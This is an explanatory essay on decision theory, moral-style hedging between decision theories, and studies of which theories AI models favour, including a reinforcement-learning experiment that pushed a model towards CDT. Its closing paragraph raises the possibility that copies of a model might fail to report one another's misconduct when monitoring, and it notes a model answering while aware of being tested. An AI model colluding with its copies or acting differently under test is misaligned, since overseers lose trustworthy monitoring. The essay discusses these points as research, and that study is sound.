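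Showing that agents who run the CDT procedure earn less is therefore not enough to refute the CDT criterion. The argument also needs the principle that a correct criterion never recommends using a procedure that violates it. Garfinkel was more attracted to the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. UDT violates this second principle in MacAskill's bomb case, where it recommends burning to death to avoid a much smaller cost. No criterion satisfies both principles in every case, and Garfinkel tentatively preferred CDT.

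Bensinger replied that a general policy of never making things worse makes things worse, because predictors respond to it. He quoted Demski, who compares objecting to the bomb with accepting a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, losing, and then complaining that the bet was irrational. He also asked why anyone should accept Garfinkel's principle. If people just like to feel that their acts have good effects, he doubted that this feeling was worth what they would lose by following CDT. Garfinkel thought the dispute came down to intuition and didn't know what else either side could appeal to.

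Someone else in the discussion asked why there had to be a single correct criterion. Economists have proved that no voting system can have every property people want, and the same might be true of decision theories. If correctness depends only on fit with considered judgements, people have to decide which principle to give up, and they may reasonably decide differently. On this view, the theory a person would endorse on reflection is the correct one for her, not evidence of some further truth. Her present habits matter only as a starting point that she can revise.

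### Builders who disagree and still build the same AI

These disputes often make no difference to what people should build. Schwarz notes that everyone agrees you should commit to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction is made. For the same reason, a builder who accepts CDT should want her AI to take one box against predictors that will scan it later, to leave the extra $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, and to pay the counterfactual mugger if the coin will be tossed after she builds the AI.

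The agreement ends when the builder's choice is correlated with something it doesn't cause. In the second half of the table, she can't influence the prediction, the other team or the distant civilisation.

| Situation | Builder who accepts CDT | Builder who accepts EDT |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor will scan the finished AI | One box | One box |
| One team builds two AIs that will face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and cares about both | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
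| A predictor has already scanned the builder and forecast her design | Both boxes | One box |
| Two rival teams that think alike each build one of the AIs, and neither AI can inspect the other | Defect | Cooperate, if the designs are likely enough to match |
| The AI could share resources with a civilisation no signal can reach | Share nothing in hope of a return | Perhaps share some |

Garfinkel gives less than a 10% chance that finding the correct criterion will help anyone avoid large accidental harm from AI. He argues that followers of CDT and EDT already agree about how a given AI will behave and how much it will earn, and that engineers need to know which designs are safe. That is a good reason not to wait for philosophers before building a system that has to deal with future predictors. The argument is less convincing for decisions about how to divide space, where rival developers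 may think alike and the most ambitious proposals concern civilisations that no one can influence.

### Counting every theory you might believe

A builder who reaches the second half of the table may not know which decision theory to follow. She could follow the one she finds most likely, an approach called *My Favourite Theory*. MacAskill proposed in 2016 that she instead multiply each option's value under each theory by her credence in that theory, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this approach *maximising expected choiceworthiness* when they apply it to moral uncertainty. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it.

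MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) give several arguments for this kind of hedging in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes are each worth exactly $990,000 under EDT. Under CDT, taking both is worth $980,000 more. Someone who is 90% confident in EDT seems to have a good reason to take both, since she loses nothing under EDT by doing so. If the transparent box is empty instead, the two options are worth the same under CDT, but taking only the opaque box is worth much more under EDT, so even someone who is 90% confident in CDT should take only the opaque box.

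The size of the stakes also seems to matter. Suppose the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a life-saving drug if the predictor expected the chooser to leave the gum. Most people would leave the gum even if they found CDT more convincing. But taking both boxes seems better if both might hold a million doses and, under EDT, taking only the opaque one would gain at most an extra stick of gum. In a study that shares several authors with the paper, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

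An anti-realist thinks no decision theory is correct, but she can still be uncertain about which one she would endorse after long reflection. She can then average over the theories she might endorse, much as an AI would under Christiano's proposal.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Suppose the transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life. If nobody else is involved, averaging the two theories' values by credence favours taking only the opaque box when the chooser's credence in EDT is above 1/9.8, or about 10%.

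MacAskill and colleagues point out that other people, perhaps many, probably face similar problems in the future or elsewhere in the universe. Her choice is evidence about what they will do. Suppose that taking one box raises the probability that each of them does the same by one percentage point. Under EDT, each such person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. Under CDT they add nothing, because her choice has no effect on them.

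With about 11,300 of these people, taking one box gains 1,000 lives according to EDT and loses 1 life according to CDT. If she has only 1% credence in EDT, the expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives and the expected loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives. She should therefore take one box, even though she is 99% confident that doing so is a mistake. At 1% credence, she needs only 1,025 people to break even, which is few compared with the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom estimates Earth alone could support.

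The wager applies only to people who care about what happens to strangers, since someone who wants only her own dose has nothing extra at stake. It works for FDT as well as EDT, because FDT also counts some non-causal connections between people. This helps against an objection in *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence*. In the post's example, an honest predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Under EDT she pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it has no effect on whether the house has them.

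One reader replied that a theory shouldn't lose all credence over a single bad result, because then every theory might lose it. Someone who gives EDT no credence can still use FDT in the wager instead, and FDT recommends ignoring the letter.

### Do the theories share a unit?

The averaging rule needs a common scale for comparing theories, which is a serious problem in ethics. There is no obvious way to compare how much a utilitarian theory favours saving five lives with how much a theory of rights forbids killing one person to do it. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, because CDT and EDT can assign the same value to every outcome, such as a life saved, and differ only in the probabilities they use.

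A critic might say that this common scale unfairly favours EDT, whose stakes increase with the number of correlated agents. A similar problem arises in comparing total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by total happiness, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by average happiness. If we set the two views' stakes equal in a world with one person, the total view has far more at stake in a world with many people.

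MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of bias with a case where EDT has less at stake than CDT. A woman can take $10,000 for a good charity, as well as an opaque box that may hold another $20,000 for the charity. Her evil twin always makes the same choice in a problem with half the money, and gives his winnings to an organisation that does as much harm per dollar as her charity does good. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still worth $10,000 more. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box would normally be worth $9,600 more, but the harm from the twin's winnings cuts this to $4,800. This is a good reply. Someone could still score each theory's preferred act 1 and its rival 0, but that would give a choice about a stick of gum the same importance as a choice about a million lives.

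### A very small credence

With enough correlated people, the wager works at almost any credence in EDT. Suppose there are 10¹⁶ of them and the woman gives EDT one chance in a billion. The expected gain from taking one box is 10⁻⁹ × 0.088 × 10¹⁶, or 880,000 lives, and the loss is about one life. This resembles fanaticism, except that the tiny probability concerns a theory of rationality instead of an event. Anyone who rejects fanaticism about events can reject this version of the wager for the same reasons.

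But the wager doesn't depend on such a small credence. Nearly a third of philosophers favour taking one box, so it would be hard to defend giving their view only a one-in-a-billion chance. With 20% credence in EDT, averaging favours one box in the medical case even without any correlated people.

An infinite universe makes the argument more extreme. To compare infinite amounts of value, MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that adds up expected value in larger and larger regions around the chooser. One act is better than another if it has more expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions expand, the stakes grow without limit under EDT but stay the same under CDT, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to favor EDT's choice. However, the rule's verdict can change if the same people live the same lives in different places. The paper therefore concludes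 only that people who don't want most infinite worlds to be incomparable will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

### People who do the opposite

Some agents might be more likely to take both boxes if she takes one. Suppose 6,000 people are one percentage point more likely to do what she does, and 5,000 are one point more likely to do the opposite. The stakes under EDT are then 8.8 + 1,000 × 0.088 = 96.8 lives in favour of taking one box. If the two numbers are swapped, the total is 8.8 − 88 = −79.2, so EDT favours taking both.

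MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, so EDT will usually have more at stake in one direction or the other. They expect more people to resemble the chooser than to do the opposite, unless she has reason to think she is unusual. This is plausible when everyone faces the same boxes and wants to save lives, but much less clear for choices about the long-term future, where people who think alike may want different things. For instance, her spending resources on promoting her values is also evidence that people with opposed values are promoting theirs. A small error about which group is larger could then make the wager recommend the wrong act.

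### Who chooses the rule for choosing?

Averaging is a theory about what to do under uncertainty, and she may be unsure it is correct. She might give some credence to My Favourite Theory, under which she would take both boxes in the wager. She then needs a further rule for choosing between averaging and My Favourite Theory, and she may be uncertain about that rule too. This regress has no obvious end. MacAskill and colleagues call it a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

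It is also unclear what "should" means in the claim that people who are uncertain should hedge. In ethics, philosophers can say that the correct moral theory determines what is morally right, and that rationality determines what to do when we don't know which theory is correct. CDT and EDT are already theories of rationality, so philosophers can't readily draw the same distinction here. The paper leaves open whether people ought to hedge at all, and argues only that if they should, altruists should usually act as EDT recommends.

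The regress is harmless when every rule she takes seriously recommends the same act. An institution can stop it by adopting a rule and allowing for later revision. Neither helps much with the wager, where the rules disagree and the choice may be permanent.

### A parliament of theories

A parliament like the one Bostrom suggested for ethical theories could also represent decision theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. Suppose CDT has 99 seats and EDT has one, and a randomly chosen delegate decides each vote unless they reach a deal. In the first vote, CDT has 1 unit at stake and EDT has 1,000, and in the second the stakes are reversed.

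Without a deal, the CDT side expects 0.99 × 1,001, or about 991 units, and the EDT delegate expects about 10. If the CDT side gives up the first vote in return for a guaranteed win in the second, each gets 1,000. So the parliament can respond to large stakes even when a theory has very few seats. But the wager leaves little to trade, because correlated people raise the stakes for EDT in vote after vote. If each vote has 1 unit at stake under CDT and 1,000 under EDT, the EDT delegate has no low-stakes vote to give up and wins only 1% of the time.

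| Rule, with 1% credence in EDT | What it recommends in the wager | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Both boxes | A theory that is more likely than any other |
| Averaging | One box | A shared unit of value |
| Parliament | Usually both boxes | A way to bargain and a fallback |

A parliament keeps a theory that a government barely believes from determining its choices, but it sometimes ignores enormous stakes. The threats that undermined the random fallback for ethical theories matter less here, because delegates who share values have no reason to want a hell. But the delegates need a decision theory to bargain with one another, so a parliament doesn't avoid the regress.

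Hedging works best when the thing being decided can be divided. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, was already putting substantial resources behind each of several worldviews it found highly plausible. *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (Muehlhauser 2017) says the grantmaker's method for doing this was still largely intuitive, and lists as an open question whether there is any reasonable way to make decisions while unsure which decision theory is correct. A government could likewise reserve a small share of distant resources for sharing with other civilisations, but some choices can't be divided, such as whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

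### Paying to find out

Someone who is unsure sometimes does best to learn more before deciding. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves, in terms anyone can understand, which decision theory is correct. A woman can buy the book before she chooses between the boxes of medicine. Neither theory by itself gives her a reason to buy it, because under EDT, doing so and then taking one box is $5 worse than just taking one box, and under CDT the same is true of taking both.

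If she averages with 50% credence in each theory, she has a very good reason to want the book. Without it she takes one box, which loses one life if CDT is correct, so the book saves half a life on average. A government that is unsure how to divide the galaxy has a similar reason to delay and fund research, provided that nobody else will settle the matter while it waits. An anti-realist would not expect a proof that one theory is correct, but might pay for a book that told her what she would come to endorse.

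## Which decision theories do current AI models favour?

People still disagree about which decision theory is correct, but when researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each in 2026, both models named functional decision theory (FDT) every time. The figures come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, which is mainly about Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a model with less settled views.

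A model's answer to a direct question may not predict what it would choose in a particular case, so researchers also test models on cases.

### What DTBench measures

The main test is DTBench, which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given scenario, and 130 questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing gets 40% on the first set, and the highest achievable score should be about 100% because a second expert checked every answer.

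The best models are close to that ceiling. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of the factual questions correctly. But a model can know what a theory recommends without agreeing with it, and the index leaves out the attitude questions because they have no correct answers.

Answers to some attitude questions depend on more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an AI to act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model being tested must say whether the assistant has a duty to warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who accepts EDT could also think the assistant has no such duty. Cooper calls such questions confounded.

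### Stronger models side with CDT less often

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored better on the factual questions were also more likely to favour EDT over CDT. The benchmark's creators re-examined this with newer models in 2026. The table shows how strongly a model's rejection of CDT correlates with three other things, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. TextArena is a separate measure of general ability.

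| Models | DTBench factual score | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models only) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

A straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in the factual scores among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's (these are the squared correlations). The correlation is 0.8 across all companies and 0.78 without Anthropic, so the trend isn't limited to one developer.

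Anthropic's newer flagship models are also more capable, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next could explain their attitudes just as well as capability. One possibility is the text that the company trains on.

Anthropic has reported the same trend in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. The trend appears in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and in its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. For the later card, Anthropic also varied how much computation each model could use before answering. With more computation, models did better on the factual questions and agreed with EDT more often.

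That result is harder to attribute to training text, because a model's training is the same however long it thinks. But it isn't conclusive, because when the benchmark's creators ran a similar check on the most recent models, extra effort hardly improved the models' factual scores, which left the results too noisy to learn much from.

Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 list no decision theory evaluation, so they can't be used to check the trend further.

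### Is it really EDT?

DTBench scores attitudes by whether they agree with EDT or CDT. FDT agrees with EDT on nearly all of its questions, so a model that followed FDT would score much like one that followed EDT. The benchmark includes very few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT usually deny that their theory recommends giving up smoking in realistic versions. It also includes only a few problems like Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, where EDT and the updateless theories disagree.

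Anthropic looked for the difference in Mythos 5's written reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a closely related theory would recommend.

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT | 90 | Their shared answer, all 90 times |
| FDT agrees with CDT against EDT | 12 | FDT's answer 10 times |

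If the model were following EDT, it should have agreed with EDT in the 12 cases in the second row, but it did so at most twice. However, 12 cases is a small sample, and Anthropic had no expert labels to show whether the model was right about what FDT recommends.

One transcript uses a variant of the termite letter in which the predictor asks for $100 million and the possible loss is a $150 million scandal. Mythos 5 worked out that EDT recommends paying and that CDT and FDT recommend refusing, and it refused. It also recognised the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and wrote down which answer was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

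Opus 4.7 fits FDT less neatly. Cooper went through the questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT and set aside the confounded ones, which left 17. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so Opus 4.7 was departing from both. One was a variant of the smoking lesion in which it chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT, and EDT with the tickle defence, recommend the equivalent of smoking. It is safer to describe recent models as leaning away from CDT than as following any one theory.

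### Smaller prizes and different prompts

In an informal test in early 2026, seven models gave their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). The tester then asked whether they would change their minds if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

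It may seem that a model with a real commitment to taking one box should not switch. But with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected amounts under EDT are now:

- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. FDT gives the same recommendation, because each policy has the same expected value as the corresponding choice, and CDT recommends both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes. Grok got about the same numbers but still took one box, which none of the main theories recommends at that accuracy. Claude also stayed with one box, reasoning that a reliable predictor would still leave it $1 better off. It added that the size of the prize had accounted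 for some of the original appeal of taking one box.

The same tester asked about the smoking lesion. All the models that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but so does EDT if the tickle defence works. The test was small, and the tester warned that the word "personal" may have influenced the answers and that some models' confidence had changed with slightly different prompts.

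Wording had a larger effect in another test. Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default prompt, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Its choice under the default prompt conflicted with FDT, the theory it named as correct 100 times out of 100.

### Why might stronger models reject CDT?

*Better reasoning* may be the explanation, if the arguments against CDT are good and stronger models are better at following them. The effect of extra thinking supports this a little. But most of the decision theorists who answered the 2009 PhilPapers survey favoured two-boxing, as CDT recommends, even though they understood the arguments very well.

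Oesterheld and colleagues found evidence against the idea that all models have the same bias towards EDT and stronger ones are just better at working out which answer is EDT's. They grouped factual and attitude questions about the same scenario. If the idea were right, a model's understanding of a scenario should predict its attitude there, and its general ability should add nothing to the prediction. However, general ability still helped to predict attitudes.

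*Training text* is another possible explanation. People on LessWrong, where FDT and UDT are popular, have written a great deal about Newcomb-like problems. In an informal test in 2025, some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common there that few academic philosophers would use. A company that trained more heavily on LessWrong, or on text its users had influenced, might produce models that reject CDT. Other companies' models could learn to reject it too by training on Claude's answers. Training on such text would explain Mythos 5's familiarity with the letter problem, but nobody outside the companies can check how much of it each model has learned from.

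*Deference* could also matter, because a model may give the answer it predicts some group of people wants. Fable's switch when told to ignore philosophers suggests that philosophers' views had been influencing it towards taking two boxes. Perhaps Claude models also try to predict what Anthropic would like them to say, though the prompt about philosophers doesn't test this directly.

These explanations are compatible, and comparing released models is a poor way to tell them apart because companies change many things at once. Training otherwise identical models with and without the LessWrong material would be a better test.

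### How rewards can teach a model to take both boxes

Companies train these models on examples of text and also by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what a simple learner of this kind does when its surroundings respond to its general policy as well as its individual acts.

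Suppose a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Careful driving may look best in this experiment. But if the cars always drive carefully and other drivers know it, those drivers will start cutting them off, and journeys will take longer than the experiment suggested.

Newcomb's problem shows why a learner can go wrong. In one version, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The learner takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p, fills that box with probability p.

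- **When it takes one box,** it earns 10 × p on average.
- **When it takes both,** it earns 10 × p + 5.

Taking both earns 5 more at every value of p, and the learner favours the act that has earned more, so it takes both more and more often. Its average income is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), or 5 + 5p. As its choices lower p from 1 to 0, its average income falls from 10 to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one where every act the learner takes is the best one given that it follows the policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every act and that its estimates become accurate. If it stopped trying every act, it could keep taking one box.

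Reinforcement learning favours CDT's answer here because the predictor responds to the learner's general tendency and can't tell which act the learner will take this time. If it predicted each individual act with 99% accuracy, taking one box would earn 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 on average and taking both would earn 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.1. The same learner would then learn to take one box, so reinforcement learning doesn't always favour CDT's answer.

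### The Kimi experiment

Copies of a language model are in much the same position. They have the same probability of cooperating, but each produces its answer separately, so one may cooperate while the other defects. In the Kimi experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before. A copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. If both cooperate with probability p, each gets −p + 2p = p points on average, so the best shared policy is to always cooperate.

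The researchers wrote 32 prompts that told this story in different ways. In one, two stallholders at a fair run on the same model and must each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. Early in training, Kimi reasoned that cutting was better whatever the other stall did, but that an identical model would reach the same conclusion as it did. It therefore held its price.

At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then subtracted the average grade of all 16. Training made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows these results for different numbers of cooperating answers.

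| Answers that cooperate | Average grade of the group | Each cooperator, relative to average | Each defector, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 15 | 0.94 | −0.07 | +1.06 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 1 | 0.06 | −1.06 | +0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

With eight cooperators, for example, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors and gets (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors and gets (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 1.07. Defectors score above the average in any mixed group and cooperators score below it, so training reinforces defection. Yet the average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls as training makes Kimi defect more often.

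This happens because the method compares answers within a group while holding the other answers fixed, as CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. If it compared whole groups instead, 16 cooperators would beat 16 defectors, 1 point to 0.

The researchers stopped training after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers, when it had converged. In 1,000 answers to an open question about which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had agreed only with EDT.

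The benchmark result alone might mean only that Kimi had learned to defect against copies, since some of the questions are about doing that. The open question gives better evidence that its general views had changed, because it doesn't describe a game. However, one reader who favours FDT thought that FDT probably also recommends defecting in this training set-up. If so, learning to defect there isn't necessarily learning CDT, though CDT offers the more straightforward argument for defecting.

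The experimenters caution that their result may not carry over to the way companies train models. They used a very simple environment, designed to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. Companies are unlikely to train their models on direct copies of this game, and in more realistic settings with several AIs the push towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier. Companies might also easily cancel it with other training. On the other hand, companies may do far more training with several AIs than this experiment did. Nobody has a good estimate of the overall effect.

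Released models have been trending away from causal decision theory (CDT), so any push towards it has not been strong enough to reverse the trend. One possible reason is that most training that involves several AIs has them cooperate rather than compete. One researcher suspects that this kind of training is the main cause of the trend.

### Attitudes to risk

Researchers know less about how models treat risk in choices like the one between the cautious and ambitious plans. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, including gambles, and estimated the models' utilities from their answers. In larger models, the estimated utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible results.

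This suggests that larger models come closer to satisfying the axioms, but it doesn't show that they maximise expected *value*. A model whose utility was the square root of value would fit the pattern perfectly and still choose the cautious plan. A good fit on ordinary gambles also doesn't show what a model would do with a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize.

Observing models' choices gives more direct evidence of how they act than asking for their opinions. *KALEI* (Videnov, 2026) presents a platform that puts models in games based on gambling and scores them on ten traits, including risk tolerance and susceptibility to bias. But a model that bets boldly in a casino game could still advise a government to be cautious, so a designer would need to test both.

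Models are also inconsistent in ways that a single risk-tolerance score would not show. Cooper and colleagues check whether models' probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions fit together, for example whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Even the best models are well below full consistency. A model can therefore identify what each decision theory recommends almost perfectly and still lack the coherent beliefs needed to apply one.

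### Where a model's decision theory comes from

The rewards in the Kimi experiment depended only on points in a game and contained no information about how people decide or what they would endorse on reflection. They still changed which theory the model called correct. A company could cause a similar change by accident while trying to make its models better at negotiating or working in teams, and the resulting theory would match how people decide, or how they would endorse deciding on reflection, only by chance.

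Uniform answers also match human practice poorly. If a model's answer is FDT 100 times out of 100, it matches neither the public, which is much more evenly divided over Newcomb's problem, nor the specialists, most of whom favour taking both boxes. Someone who wants an AI to decide as people do would have to deliberately train it to do so.

Models agree with EDT more often when they think for longer, but this may not show what people would endorse on reflection, because models start from attitudes that their training gave them and people might start from different ones. If training on LessWrong produced the models' attitudes, their agreement adds little to what LessWrong readers already believed. This makes it more important to check a model's starting attitudes before people rely on it to settle such questions.

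Asking a model directly is not enough to check which decision theory it favours. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy is irrational, up from none before. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times. Its reasoning concluded, in agreement with most of LessWrong, that cooperating is rational.

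DTBench has a similar limit, because its questions describe predictors and copies that the model never actually interacts with. Anthropic tests decision theory partly because copies of a model that leans towards EDT might be less useful for monitoring one another. A developer could test this by planting misconduct in one copy's work, having another copy check it, and counting how often the misconduct is reported.
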